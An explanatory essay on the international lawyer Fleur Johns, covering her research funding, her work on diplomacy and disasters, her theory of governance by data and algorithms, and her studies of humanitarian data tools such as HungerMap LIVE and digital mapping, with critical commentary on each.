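# Fleur Johns on governance by data, and her place in Australian research on automated decision-making

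## The fellowship on diplomats, disasters and international law

Fleur Johns is an international lawyer and legal theorist. Much of her work in the past decade concerns how digital technology affects the way states and international organisations govern. She studied at the University of Melbourne and Harvard, practised as a project finance lawyer in New York, then worked as an academic at Sydney Law School and UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales). She returned to Sydney Law School as Dean in 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *Professor Fleur Johns returns to lead Sydney Law School* (2025). Her books include a co-written study of law and dam-building in the Mekong basin and *#Help* (2023), on digital data in humanitarian aid. The largest grant that UNSW lists for her funded a study of how diplomats acquire their knowledge of disasters.

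### The award

The Australian Research Council (ARC), a government body, funded most of this work. Its Discovery Projects typically support a small team for about three years, while a Future Fellowship supports one mid-career researcher on one project for four years. The ARC's *Minister's Approval for ARC Future Fellowships for Funding Commencing in 2024 Schedule* (2024) lists each fellowship under one university and one named leader.

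A chief investigator is a researcher named on a grant as responsible for leading the work, and the title applies only to that grant. UNSW's page *Professor Fleur Johns* lists her as first-named chief investigator on two Discovery Projects and as a participating investigator on a Canadian grant that two Toronto researchers led. It lists the fellowship with no such title. This matters in her case because the published investigator lists of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a research centre of several Australian universities, do not name her.

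The fellowship, "Diplomatic Knowledge, Disasters and the Future of International Legal Order" (FT200100656), is worth A$951,471. This is an ordinary sum for the scheme. The University of Melbourne's *Australian Research Council Future Fellows announced* reports fifteen fellowships worth A$13.8 million in total, or about A$920,000 each. The ARC awards up to a hundred of these fellowships a year across all disciplines. Ten in the 2020 round went to UNSW, and Johns was the only legal scholar in the country to receive one, according to *Hub member Fleur Johns awarded Future Fellowship*, a notice from the Allens Hub, the UNSW centre for technology law to which she belonged.

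Accounts differ on when the fellowship ended. UNSW gives 2021–2024 in its list of her grants and 2021–2025 in the biography on the same page, and the University of Sydney's *Professor Fleur Johns* also gives 2021–2025. A four-year award that began in early 2021 would end around the start of 2025, so the end dates may differ by only a few weeks.

"Rule by data" is not the fellowship's title, though the confusion is understandable because data is a main theme of Johns's wider work. For example, she co-edited *Global Governance by Data* (Johns, Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche, 2026), a volume on "algorithmic rule".

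### Governing by data, and making rules about data

Governance by data means steering people, places or events by collecting and analysing digital data. It differs from "data governance", which means making rules about data. Viljoen's *Democratic Data* describes data governance law as the legal regime that "regulates how data about people is collected, processed, and used".

During a flood, a relief agency might count the phones in each district and send its trucks where the counts have jumped. That is governing by data, whereas a privacy statute that stops a phone company from selling its customers' location records is a rule about data. The agency may be acting lawfully or unlawfully, whether or not any statute covers the phones.

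The two affect each other. In the published version of the article, *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Viljoen argues that data puts people into relations with one another as groups, and that individual rights cannot deal with the effects on those groups. If so, a privacy law built on individual consent will miss much of what happens in the flooded district, where data from one family's phone affects whether the whole street gets water. Johns writes mostly about what data lets officials see and do, and who gains or loses by it.

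### The research problem and the plan

The fellowship started from the problem that governments often fail to act together after a natural disaster because they disagree about the facts and about what ought to be done. For example, two embassies in the affected capital might send home different estimates of the damage and different views on whether the host government should have to admit foreign rescue teams.

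According to the Allens Hub, Johns planned first to study how diplomats acquire and share the scientific, environmental, political, social and economic knowledge that they act on or use to advise their governments. She would examine the sources, formats and media they used. She would then identify shortcomings and blind spots in these practices, and finally propose remedies and work out what the findings meant for the theory of international legal order.

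She planned to study three disasters of the 2010s: the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, the Nepal earthquake of 2015, and Hurricane Dorian in 2019. Japan is a rich state with a large bureaucracy, Nepal is poor and landlocked, and Dorian did its worst damage in the Bahamas, a small island country. Foreign diplomats therefore probably depended on quite different sources in each disaster.

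The pandemic came before the project had begun, and Johns was already reconsidering both the cases and the fieldwork. She does not appear to have named substitute disasters since. In a discussion of her research in *Encounters in International Law* (Du and Johns, 2026), she described her current project as a study of the law of diplomatic and consular relations, with little published so far. She traced it to her earlier work on Mekong dams and on digital technology, which had brought her into regular contact with diplomats and officials of international organisations. Through that contact, she sometimes felt she was doing a version of diplomatic work herself.

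Johns seems to have replaced the three cases with a different kind of study, with more law and theory and less reconstruction of particular emergencies. She does not describe the change in those terms, and some fieldwork may still appear. But the change matters for the original question, because treaties and court rulings are much less useful for finding out where an ambassador got the casualty figures than for learning what the law expects of a diplomat.

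### Disasters in the published work

Some of the fellowship's work still dealt with disasters. Johns (2023) reviewed three books on law and catastrophe in *Disastrous Law*, an essay in which she acknowledges the fellowship by number. Flavia Zorzi Giustiniani's book sets out the international rules that apply in disasters. Shigenori Matsui's is about Japanese law and the events of 2011, so Johns did cover one of the planned cases, though by reviewing another scholar's study. Saptarishi Bandopadhyay's is about catastrophe and the making of the modern state.

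Johns read them alongside the International Law Commission's 2016 Draft Articles on the Protection of Persons in the Event of Disasters. The Commission is a United Nations body that codifies and develops international law. Her subtitle includes the phrase "the shock-absorption of disaster". Her criticism is roughly that international law softens the effects of a disaster but leaves alone much of what made some people so exposed to it.

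The draft's treatment of vulnerability shows this best. Article 6 requires those who respond to a disaster to take the needs of the particularly vulnerable into account. Johns grants that one could read this as requiring a thorough inquiry into why some people are more at risk, and expansive measures in their favour. But the commission stresses in its commentary that "vulnerable" is a neutral term, and she expects that anyone who used the article to claim affirmative action would struggle. She also notes that the commission explicitly rejected an approach based on root causes.

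Johns also found little help on vulnerability in the books. Matsui says almost nothing about it except that Japanese law shows no concern for vulnerable minorities, and Zorzi Giustiniani's index has a single entry for it. Bandopadhyay suggests in passing that the idea may come from colonial ways of marking out dangerous places and people in need of saving. Funding is also short. According to figures Johns cites, the share of aid aimed at reducing disaster risk rose between 2018 and 2020 but stayed under 8%, and many of the countries at highest risk received the least.

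The wording of Article 6 may not matter much. Dire Tladi, one of the lawyers Johns cites, concluded that the draft articles would probably have no effect on relief practice. If Tladi is right, a bolder article might have had none either, and the problem is what states are willing to accept. The essay concerns one half of the fellowship's problem, the disagreement over what states owe to people in a disaster. It draws on books and legal texts, and does not try to settle how diplomats learn what has happened.

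### From disasters to diplomacy

Johns's "Rehoming Diplomacy: Privilege and Possibility in the International Law of Diplomatic Relations" appeared in the *University of Toronto Law Journal* in 2024. "Privilege" has a technical sense here, since diplomats enjoy privileges and immunities such as protection from arrest. International law textbooks typically give privileges and immunities a short section of their own.

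Johns argues that the law of diplomacy is more than an extension of foreign policy. She told Du that the legal story of diplomacy "has not really been written yet", and that political scientists do not treat the subject as central either. She sees in this law a set of techniques for approaching conflict and living with difference, which lawyers could study in their own right. She also wants to connect it with work in anthropology and history that uses "diplomacy" more loosely, to describe relations between humans and the non-human world. It is still hard to judge how useful the metaphor will be to lawyers, because an ambassador has a sending state, a mandate and someone to report to, and it is not obvious what the equivalents would be in dealings with a river.

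Johns worked out the legal side most fully for consuls, the officials who look after a state's nationals abroad. *On consular internationalism* (2025), which credits the fellowship by title and number, begins from two treaties. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) has diplomats represent their state and negotiate for it, while the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963) has consuls protect nationals, transmit documents, inspect vessels, and issue passports and visas. International lawyers have paid attention when a state denies a foreign prisoner access to a consul, because such disputes have reached the International Court of Justice, but they have mostly left other consular work to national bureaucracies.

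Johns thinks this is a mistake, for two reasons. First, demand for consular help is growing as more people live and travel abroad and as upheavals linked to climate change multiply. This is the argument's closest link to the fellowship's theme of disasters. Second, Johns argues that people who hold no office help to shape legal relations between countries through their dealings with consulates, whereas international law is usually seen as the work of states, international organisations and the elites around them. These people press claims about visas, detained relatives, adoptions or deaths, and some of those claims go on to court. It follows that the international legal order depends for its survival on all sorts of people continuing to defer to it, and not only on what states say.

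Johns acknowledges that people who apply for visas generally have little room to negotiate with consular staff or challenge them, and that those with the means to cross borders and use courts or social media are far better placed than everyone else. She also acknowledges that consular work has a long association with commerce and empire. She replies that firm borders take constant legal effort to maintain, so they are less settled than they feel to the person at the counter, and lawyers who notice this may be able to use it to help those with the worst odds. She calls this a wager, which is fair because the lawsuits she examines can show people contesting consular decisions, but much more evidence would be needed to show that the weakest of them gain.

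We cannot tell from dates alone which of her other publications belong to the fellowship. Klonowska (2024), in *Rethinking Community in a Divided World*, introduced Johns as a Future Fellow before her Asser Lecture in The Hague that year. But the lecture was about the idea of community in cases before the International Court of Justice, and Johns did not present it there as part of the diplomacy project.

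### Where digital data comes in

The fellowship's stated subject was diplomatic knowledge of every kind, so an ambassador's phone call to a minister would have counted as much as a satellite map. But the plan left room for data because it asked about the sources, formats and media through which diplomats learn things, and some of these are now satellite maps, dashboards and social media feeds. The fellowship also built on an earlier ARC project on data science in humanitarian aid.

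Du places both *#Help* and Johns's 2021 Kirby Lecture, on digital technology and statehood, within the research on diplomatic knowledge. But Johns says in the same conversation that the work towards *#Help* was "partly funded" by a project on which the computer scientist Wayne Wobcke was her co-chief investigator. That was the earlier humanitarian project. Since it funded only part of the work, the fellowship could also have paid for some.

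Data is at most a minor topic in the two articles that carry the fellowship's number. *Disastrous Law* is about how the law deals with responsibility and vulnerability. The consular article mentions social media platforms, alongside courts, as a means of pressing a claim, but bases its argument on treaties and judgments. Digital technology may feature more in Johns's later work, since she says she wants to use the law of diplomacy to think about relations between people and machines. However, she expects her research to slow for about five years while she is Dean.

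## How data and algorithms come to govern: the argument across Johns's writing

Johns came to algorithms through her earlier work on dams. In her dialogue with Du, she explains that people who lived off the Mekong had little chance of stopping a dam in court, and that conflicts that might have become lawsuits elsewhere often became conflicts over scientific and financial models. Some of those models used algorithms to handle uncertainty, so she began to study algorithms. She then grew unsure that they were the right place to start. Because algorithms learn from data, it seemed more promising to her to ask where the data comes from, where it goes and who has rights over it.

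Her central claim has stayed fairly steady since then. When officials or companies analyse data, they place people, places and things in relation to one another, and these relations can affect someone's legal position even if no statute or court created them. Bennett Moses, Johns and Joyce (2018), in *Data Associations in Global Law and Policy*, call these relations "associations" and distinguish tracing them from considering the "problems" that technology makes for law. Johns and Noll, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Critical International Law and Technology* (2023), describe some scholarship in their field as "solutionist", meaning that its aim is to find answers that will restore order after a technological upset. Johns's reluctance to propose fixes therefore seems deliberate. Readers may still fairly ask whether her argument explains more than the familiar complaints about privacy,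 bias and opacity, and whether a lawyer could use it.

### The list and the algorithm

Johns's short 2014 essay *The Turn to Data Analytics and International Law* opens with a flight for which a friend had booked her seat and paid in cash before dropping out of the trip. Johns had also asked for a special meal. None of this is suspicious in itself, but border software checks for signs such as a cash payment, a split booking or certain meal choices, and a combination of them can bring a passenger to an officer's attention.

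Border control uses both lists and algorithms. A list names the people or things that a rule applies to, such as those under a United Nations travel ban or on the US no-fly list. It is durable and easy for many countries to apply, but it doesn't include the reasons for its entries. An algorithm, in Johns's sense, is a set of encoded rules for processing data, and it can often adjust its own operation as new data arrives. It extends border control to people who are not on any list, because it groups records by how strongly they correlate with information from past events.

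Algorithms also help to produce the lists. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, governments vote on which animals and plants to list for protection. Proposals typically include the output of software that models where a species lives, and a listing then prompts more modelling. The UN Security Council's list of people linked to Al-Qaida and the Taliban worked similarly when Johns wrote. States that nominated someone had to describe the link, and the information they used often came partly from web-crawling programs, some of them commercial.

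Johns (2015) makes the argument at full length in *Global Governance Through the Pairing of List and Algorithm*. She suggests that the pairing is displacing other legal forms in fields from migration to nuclear non-proliferation, and she directs most of her criticism at lawyers' faith in transparency. The 2014 essay shows why. In 2008, after litigation, the UN began publishing short summaries of why each person was on the Al-Qaida list, which Johns calls "more bedtime story than reasoned justification". With CITES, the obstacle to transparency is complexity more than secrecy. She cites a report in *Science* that many scientists who use the modelling software cannot interpret its algorithms.

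This criticism of transparency goes too far, at least for sanctions. In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on a Saudi businessman's assets, partly because the authorities had never told him the evidence against him. But he knew he was on a list, whereas a passenger whom software sends to the slower queue will probably never find out why, or even that there was a reason.

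Johns also doubts that the law on discriminatory profiling fits border software. In *Lecraft v Spain* (2009), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Spain had discriminated against a citizen of African-American descent when a police officer singled her out for an identity check. A profile of that kind is stable enough for a lawyer to describe to a tribunal. The clusters in border software shift with incoming data, and a passenger may match one only for a moment. Discrimination law probably has more to offer here than Johns allows, because a shifting cluster can still pick out mostly members of one ethnic group, and a court can look at who was stopped without knowing how the software works.

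She is more persuasive about rules that apply to too many people or too few. Lawyers normally respond by asking someone to narrow or widen the rule. This assumes that whoever notices the error can also change the code, or that whoever writes the code will have to answer for its effects. The geographer Louise Amoore interviewed designers of security software and found that they might keep or delete an element depending on whether it looked "pretty" on the screen. A contractor who delivers part of a system leaves its users to deal with the consequences, though they may not understand it. Neither publishing the code nor passing a privacy statute would solve this.

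Johns points out that migration advocates have sometimes worked out an unpublished list of "safe" countries from the way authorities treated asylum applicants. She suggests that advocates could also expose a hidden pattern by generating false positives. Working backwards from past decisions is useful if somebody collects enough cases, but generating false positives is harder to recommend to a client who needs to travel.

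The essay ends by suggesting that passengers in the same pattern have a relation to one another, as "co-patterners", and that lawyers have hardly begun to work out what that relation means. This goes beyond privacy, which concerns what an agency knows about each passenger separately. But it is hard to see what claim would follow, since strangers flagged by the same software do not know about each other.

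### Governing by plan and by prototype

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how governments make society "legible", or simple enough for officials to read and act on from a distance. They draw maps, take censuses and write national economic plans. For example, a land register with one owner per plot makes tax easier to collect, but may leave out the neighbour who has always grazed a cow there. Scott argued that grand schemes built on such simplifications went wrong because they ignored local, practical knowledge.

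In *From Planning to Prototypes* (2019), Johns argues that this style of government has changed. States still plan, but they no longer need to make society legible before they act. They have also taken from business a preference for prototypes, provisional working versions that people revise while using them. Her two cases are Indonesia's national planning agency, BAPPENAS, and Pulse Lab Jakarta, a data lab that the UN and the Indonesian government set up together.

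Suppose the planners and the lab both want more poor households to have bank accounts. The planners might survey households, set a five-year target and budget for new branches. The lab might use social media posts and payment records to put an interactive map online within weeks, then change it after watching who used it. If the plan fails, critics can use the survey to show what the planners missed. Because the map has no final version, it is harder for critics to show that the map is wrong or to find when somebody made a decision.

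In *Is This the Rhizome?*, Van Den Meerssche and Gordon (2022) introduced a special issue of the journal *Law and Critique* about Johns's article. They quote her account of how officials, who once wanted their own map from on high, now want "a succession of rapid-fire snapshots" from data. They also point out that when scholars who follow Scott tell governments to respect local knowledge and attend to detail, officials who work by prototype can reply that they already do. Johns concludes that such criticism may now do little more than help the system run better, while leaving in place the inequalities that prompted it.

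She says that poor people's practical knowledge has gained a greater role in development, "arguably" without much apparent change in its politics or material effects. That qualification matters because evidence from two offices in one country can show how the style of work differs, but not that outcomes have stayed the same across the world.

Other contributors to the special issue questioned the contrast between planning and prototyping. Deval Desai and Andrew Lang re-examined Pulse Lab Jakarta through its projects on access to financial services. The lab used new tools, including interactive maps and targeted social media work, but relied on existing ways of defining and measuring the problem. Andrea Leiter and Marie Petersmann studied a technology competition that the British government and private partners ran before the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow. They found that a prototype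 was only an early step, because others also had to be able to copy the solution and use it on a large scale. This required standardisation and control, which are typical of planning. On this evidence, prototyping looks more like a layer or phase of planning than a rival to it. Johns does say that states continue to plan, but the title of her article makes the break sound sharper than it is.

Her reply in the same issue, "State changes", offers lawyers a strategy she calls "use-as-internal-critique", in which people use a prototype in ways that expose its politics and give them some leverage over it. In the banking example, a lawyer for small farmers might get the lab to map refused applications as well as open accounts. Desai and Lang also see room to intervene in the preparatory work of making different data systems fit together.

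Van Den Meerssche and Gordon worry about when a critic's involvement becomes "complete capture", and suggest that people inside the exercise may be unable to confront the colonial history behind it. A more practical problem is that the lab can adopt the farmers' suggestion and then drop it in the next version, because no judgment or statute requires the lab to keep it. The strategy would suit a lawyer who advises the lab or sits on its board better than one who represents the people on the map.

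### Loops, ladders and links

Johns wrote *Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns 2020) with Marion Fourcade, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley. The article is about the people whom software sorts. Fourcade and Johns compare machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data and draw inferences from them without explicit programming, with social learning, in which people pick up habits and expectations from those around them. Both need a steady supply of new information and build up a picture gradually. Most of the examples come from social media, and the dating app Tinder illustrates all three terms in the title.

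The loop is the exchange of data and habits between user and system. Someone swipes to accept or reject a profile on Tinder, and the app uses the swipe to decide which profiles to show next. Users also learn that they have to keep swiping if they want a date, because Tinder shows inactive users to few people. Their continued swiping gives the app more data.

A ladder is a ranking, a kind of order that Fourcade and Johns call "ordinal". School exams and sports leagues produce rankings, and Tinder used to rank its users by a desirability score. The score rose when other people liked a user's profile, and it depended on those people's own scores. For $1.99, a user could also buy half an hour near the top of other people's queues.

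Links are groupings by similarity, or "nominal" order. By 2019 Tinder said it had moved away from the desirability score, and it relied more on connecting people whose swipes showed similar tastes. This may hurt less than a low score, but a user with inconsistent tastes is harder to group, so there is some reward for consistently acting like one type of person. The app's predictions then improve because people have become more predictable.

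Fourcade and Johns argue that states increasingly depend on the same sort of data as that used in dating. Statistical agencies use supermarket scanner data to calculate consumer prices, and governments are exploring satellite images and social media as supplements to household surveys. Private companies therefore own part of the means by which a state learns about its population. States can also use data to group people in new ways. In the LPE Project's *Learning Like a State*, Fourcade argues, much as Johns does about prototypes, that officials no longer have to simplify society into fixed categories in advance, because categories emerge from regularities in the data. Even citizenship can become a matter of degree, and Fourcade and Johns cite research on how the US National Security Agency inferred people's national allegiance from their behaviour online.

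Here the argument explains more than concerns about privacy, bias or opacity do. If Tinder published its formula, kept its data secure and removed every trace of racial bias, its users would still have to keep swiping, and somebody would still be at the bottom of any ranking. Fourcade and Johns similarly see the pressure to take part in social media in general as a normal result of any system aimed at efficiency and relevance. They also cite the sociologist Sarah Brayne's finding that surveillance leads marginalised people to avoid institutions, including services they need. That could happen even if the surveillance were accurate and lawful.

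The loop is the least convincing of the three when applied to the state. Social media companies sell advertising, so they design their products to keep people on the screen, whereas a tax office has no reason to want people to log in more than necessary. Rankings and groupings are easier to apply to the state. The evidence is also rather mixed, since the article draws on other scholars' studies, press reports and at one point a remark by an unnamed heavy user. Better evidence may be hard to get. The sociologist David Beer argues that once algorithms have repeatedly shaped people's actions, the layers of feedback make the results very difficult to study. One difficulty is that it may be hard to find a comparable group whom the algorithms have not affected.

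Fourcade and Johns end with a call for political action but say they are not setting out a programme. They add that people whom a system classifies badly often try to improve their own position instead of contesting the classification. This may help explain why few of them reach a lawyer, but it is not a basis for a legal claim.

### People whom nobody addresses

The philosopher Louis Althusser imagined a police officer who shouts "hey you" in the street. The person who turns around accepts being addressed by the law and so becomes its subject. Johns tells Du that something similar happens when a community seeks humanitarian aid through an app, a theme of *#Help*. But she adds that she has also written about the opposite case in "Governance by Data", a 2021 article in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*. There she argues that the digital technologies used to govern tend to assemble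 groups of people without calling on anyone in this way.

For example, software puts an airline passenger in a cluster with other travellers and sends her to a different queue, and no official tells her that she belongs to a group. This matters for law because most legal protections start with notice, such as a charge, a letter or a refusal. Someone who does not know about a decision cannot answer it or appeal. Opacity is part of the problem, but the passenger would need to know of a decision before she could ask for an explanation. Many data systems do eventually lead to a letter or an arrest, however, and ordinary law can then apply.

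Governing by data also raises the question of whose law would apply. Jurisdiction is the authority to decide a matter, and lawyers usually tie it to a territory. Johns and Caroline Compton applied the idea to data in "Data Jurisdictions and Rival Regimes of Algorithmic Regulation", which UNSW lists as a 2020 article in *Regulation and Governance*. The flight in Johns's 2014 essay shows how systems can overlap. The same passenger may be subject to UN travel bans, US watch-lists and WorldCheck, a commercial database that sorts people and businesses into more than a dozen risk categories. One system might clear her while another flags her, and it would be unclear which court or agency could resolve the conflict.

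### The edited volume

*Global Governance by Data* (2026) grew out of exchanges with people who had already written about Johns's work. One of its editors, Gavin Sullivan, wrote *Taking on the Technicalities of International Law* in response to her 2017 article on data and international law, and praised her for showing how much the mundane practices of global governance reveal about changes in international authority. Culver was more guarded in *Sensing Possibility in International Law*, another response, noting that Johns's article advanced its claims "in a speculative or polemical mode" and asked readers to put aside demands for completeness for a moment. Her essays on lists and algorithms can reasonably be read the same way.

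In September 2022 the contributors met at Edinburgh Law School to discuss drafts. According to the UNSW Allens Hub's *Workshop at Edinburgh University leads to upcoming publication*, Sullivan's fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, a British public funder, made the event possible. One of Johns's ARC Discovery Projects helped pay for her to take part. Sullivan's fellowship also supported the introduction that Van Den Meerssche, the third editor, wrote with Gordon for the special issue on prototypes. Some of Johns's closest readers are therefore her collaborators, though contributors to the special issue still disagreed with her.

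The Hub expected the book in 2023, but Cambridge University Press scheduled the open-access volume by Johns and colleagues for July 2026. The book's general position, according to its description, is that algorithmic governance is changing how global problems become known and how "people, places, and things are drawn into legal relation". Johns used almost the same phrase about lists and algorithms in 2015. The newer emphasis is on infrastructure (the technical and legal systems that data depends on) and on the violence and inequality these systems can foster. The editors called their introduction "Groping for the shape of things", which suggests that they do not regard the theory as finished.

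Contributors to the volume by Johns and colleagues apply the idea to very different things. Karen Yeung writes about the "troubling logics" behind governments' use of machine learning for "citizen scoring". Angelina Fisher, Benedict Kingsbury and Thomas Streinz write about the Argo floats, drifting instruments that measure ocean temperature and salinity, and present the system as "an organic governance model". Because governance by data can include both scoring citizens and measuring seawater, a lawyer would need to know who controls a system and what it does to people before deciding whether to object to it.

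## Data science in humanitarian aid

Johns has examined particular data systems most closely in humanitarian aid. "Digital humanitarianism" is the use of digital data, maps and software to detect need and direct aid in poverty, displacement or disaster. In *Digital Humanitarianism* (Ravn and Johns, 2024), an interview about *#Help*, Johns says that digital humanitarianism has spread very unevenly. Aid agencies have set up innovation teams of data scientists and engineers, and technology companies have moved into aid work. She thinks the companies want to improve their reputations, deflect regulators, find new users and keep staff who like to feel they are doing good. They can also try things in an emergency that they could not, or would not, try elsewhere.

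### The Discovery Project

The ARC gave A$511,496 to "Data Science in Humanitarianism: Confronting Novel Law and Policy Challenges" (DP180100903), a Discovery Project that ran from 2018 to 2020. Johns was the first-named chief investigator, alongside the computer scientist Wayne Wobcke and the legal scholar David Nelken. Caroline Compton, who has written with Johns about data and jurisdiction, also worked on the project.

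The project's UNSW page describes two problems. The first is whether and how data science can help distribute aid without making decisions less sound or less fair. The second is how to reconcile this use of data science with long-standing principles of law and policy, or else adapt legal and policy work to it. The team mainly studied how UN agencies and similar bodies use data science to support decisions and allocate resources.

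Another concern raised on the page is that "participation" and "the public" may come to mean something radically different. In a conventional aid project, villagers might participate by going to a meeting and saying where they want the well. In a data project, they might count as participants because they carry phones, and the public might be whoever leaves a usable digital trace.

The team, which combined law and computer science, published a blog post with Pulse Lab Jakarta in 2019. Its UNSW publication list includes academic articles, press commentary, and submissions on law and policy. Several of the articles came out before the grant began, so the list reflects what the team considered relevant more than what the grant funded.

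### Estimating hunger between surveys

To find out how many people in a district are short of food, surveyors normally ask a sample of households what they have eaten and how they get by when there is not enough. This is slow and expensive, and fighting or floods can make it impossible. Nowcasting can fill the gap by using quickly available data to estimate present conditions before survey results or official figures appear.

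The project's most technical publication is about HungerMap LIVE, a website on which the UN World Food Programme (WFP) publishes such estimates. According to its launch story, WFP put its own monitoring data into one store with hazard data from the Pacific Disaster Centre, population data from the World Bank and vegetation data from NASA. It then trained machine-learning models, initially on data from 63 countries over 14 years. The inputs included population density, the brightness of lights at night, rainfall, vegetation, conflict, market prices and macroeconomic indicators.

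The models learn which combinations of these inputs tend to go with hunger in places with surveys, then apply those patterns to places without them. They estimate the share of people who do not eat enough and the share who have resorted to severe ways of coping, such as skipping meals. WFP uses the models where daily surveys would cost too much, according to WFP USA's *Leveraging Big Data and Machine Learning to Monitor Global Food Security*. Some figures on the map therefore come from surveys and others from a model, and users need to know which are which.

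WFP's slide presentation *Hunger Map LIVE* (2021) says the continuous updates should help those involved diagnose a situation in time and quickly trigger further analysis or surveys. A high estimate should therefore lead to a survey before aid is sent, so a false alarm wastes fairly little. It is more serious if the model wrongly marks a district as fine, because that district may get neither a survey nor aid.

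In *Nowcasting for hunger relief* (2023, first published online in 2022), Wobcke, Compton and colleagues, including Johns, asked what people in development expect HungerMap LIVE to do and how well its design suits that purpose. The site then covered 90 countries. The team combined computer science and statistics with interviews and close reading, a method from law and the humanities for examining what a text includes, leaves out and emphasises. Scholars do not usually apply close reading to websites.

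The promise in the study's title is better decisions about development, and the peril is that the map could mislead its users. Wobcke and colleagues suggested additions that could make the site more useful, and argued that this mixed kind of research would help officials use machine learning with more attention to history and context. They contrasted this approach with two kinds of determinism in the field, which are roughly the beliefs that technology will bring development by itself and that a country's past has already determined its future.

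Missing context could mislead someone. A district whose families live on money from relatives abroad may be dark at night and still eat well. If those payments stop, the satellite image will look the same. A person who knows the district would doubt an unchanged estimate, but a donor looking at 90 countries on one screen probably would not.

The suggestions are rather modest compared with the first of the project's two problems, since anyone who proposes improvements has more or less accepted that the map is worth improving. They are also more practical than most of what Johns writes alone, perhaps partly because of her co-authors.

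### HungerMap in 2026

HungerMap is still in use but has changed considerably. De Bray's *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (2026) reported in April that WFP had released a new version, and UN Innovation Network's *Monitoring Global Hunger in Real-time* (2026) described the system as operational in September. The new version covers more than 50 countries and forecasts food needs in 16 "hunger hotspots". Google supports its predictive modelling, while the Chinese company Alibaba helped to develop the earlier version. Wobcke and colleagues criticised a version that WFP has since replaced, which is the difficulty Johns had already noticed with governing by prototype.

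In its announcement, WFP says that each dollar it spends on acting early saves at least seven. This figure is about aid programmes and isn't evidence that the map's estimates are accurate or that anyone acts on them. WFP also says its "data footprint" shrank by 25% over the previous year, while money for monitoring hunger was declining.

This is a problem for nowcasting in particular, because the models learn from surveys. Agencies most want estimates for places that surveyors have not reached for a year, but those are also the places where they have the least data to check the estimates against. Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, observe that aid cuts have put early warning systems under great pressure to save money with AI. They recommend AI for data-rich parts of the work, and warn that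 uncritical use could cause "costly, dangerous mistakes".

### Why *#Help* is about interfaces

Johns uses "interface" to mean the screen, map, dashboard or form through which people interact with a data system. Interfaces are the main subject of her book *#Help* (2023), which draws on more than seven years of research. Much of the literature starts from algorithms or platforms instead. She told Ravn that interfaces are points of entry that anyone can examine without a leak or privileged access. Although she interviewed many data scientists and others for the book, she wanted readers to work through the politics of these tools for themselves and to feel that they were already involved.

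This lets readers check her interpretation against the screen, as long as it has not been redesigned. It also suits her interest in mid-ranking officials. She told Du that people who build digital tools for famine relief probably do not think of themselves as doing international law, though in her view they are.

Wong (2024), reviewing *#Help* for the *American Journal of International Law*, is not convinced that the interface is the right concept. The concept comes from computing and engineering, and Wong finds that Johns distinguishes it from others at length without quite showing why it should be central. Wong, a political scientist who has worked on networks, is surprised that Johns leaves out network theory, which also studies relationships. In network theory, a "broker" is someone who connects groups that would otherwise have little contact. Large aid bodies such as UN agencies and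 Médecins Sans Frontières have acted as brokers for digital tools.

Wong is right about how the tools spread, since a dashboard does not show why an agency adopted it. But a network diagram would show only that a village and an agency are connected, not that the agency's form has no box for what villagers want to report.

### Maps and the people who draw them

In *#HELP*, a 2021 lecture at Cambridge, Johns traced humanitarian mapping back to Valentine Seaman's eighteenth-century maps of yellow fever and Charles Booth's nineteenth-century maps of poverty. Her main digital case is the Missing Maps Project, which the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a US non-profit, runs with Médecins Sans Frontières and the American and British Red Cross. Local residents and a vetted network of other volunteers enter the data, and can keep updating it, through a common interface.

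The project can map people whom earlier maps missed. According to Wong, Johns worries that volunteers and donors come to see mapping as humanitarian work in itself, when it is only a means to such work. Mapping can also shift the work of documenting hardship onto the people who suffer it, while making maps cheaper for everyone else. "Participation" then includes unpaid data entry by people who may have no say in where the aid goes.

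Johns also argues that analysts of digital data tend not to care where the data came from or how people assembled it. Wong takes this to imply that digital maps distort more than older ones did. That doesn't seem obvious, because a resident who finds a mistake on a digital map may be able to correct it the same day, whereas the people on Booth's maps had no such chance.

"Digital Humanitarian Mapping and the Limits of Imagination in International Law" (2023) draws out the consequences for lawyers. International legal scholars often write as if they could change the world by helping people to reimagine it. Johns replies that projects like Missing Maps are already changing what people take for granted about the world, which makes it harder for lawyers to claim that role. She suggests that the critic Walter Benjamin's unusual idea of imagination as "purely receptive, uncreative" may fit the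 present better than the usual picture of the lawyer as a creative reformer. The first half of the argument is more persuasive than the second, because relief workers rely on maps rather than legal scholarship to find a road, but it is hard to say what a lawyer would do differently after adopting Benjamin's view.

### From a tweet to a relief decision

The chapter on populations relies heavily on MIND, a UN platform for managing information after natural disasters. MIND brings together "non-traditional" data, which companies and others have usually collected for reasons unrelated to aid.

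Suppose an earthquake damages two towns. People post about it on Twitter (now X), news sites run stories, and technology firms hold records of what their customers did that day. MIND's operators obtain some of this data under terms that its users do not see, and the platform combines it into one picture. An official notices a burst of activity from the first town and sends an assessment team there. The data shows little activity in the second town, perhaps because little happened or because the power is out. Wong notes that only certain people tweet, and that news sites cover events unevenly and can repeat falsehoods.

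A statistician would try to draw a sample that represents everyone in both towns, while the data scientist uses a proxy, a measure of something else that tends to rise and fall with need. Johns argues that officials then manage a "digital aggregate", a temporary composite of traces, which she distinguishes from a population. In this example, "the public" is the people who posted, who took part in the relief effort without being asked.

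Johns coined "sensopolitics" for this way of governing. The philosopher Michel Foucault used "biopolitics" for the way modern states manage the life and health of populations, and summed it up as "make live and let die". Johns's counterpart is "make perceive and let pass", as when the official in the example perceives the first town and lets the second pass.

Wong considers this the book's most insightful chapter and also its most overstated. She objects that Johns never really defines sensopolitics, and that evidence mostly about one platform cannot show that data has displaced work on the ground. Johns was more careful when she told Ravn that she did not mean to displace Foucault's analysis and that the new techniques often still use the vocabulary of saving lives. The evidence from MIND suggests that some officials now view the people they serve through aggregated data, but it leaves open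 how often they act on that data.

### Emergencies, states and contracts

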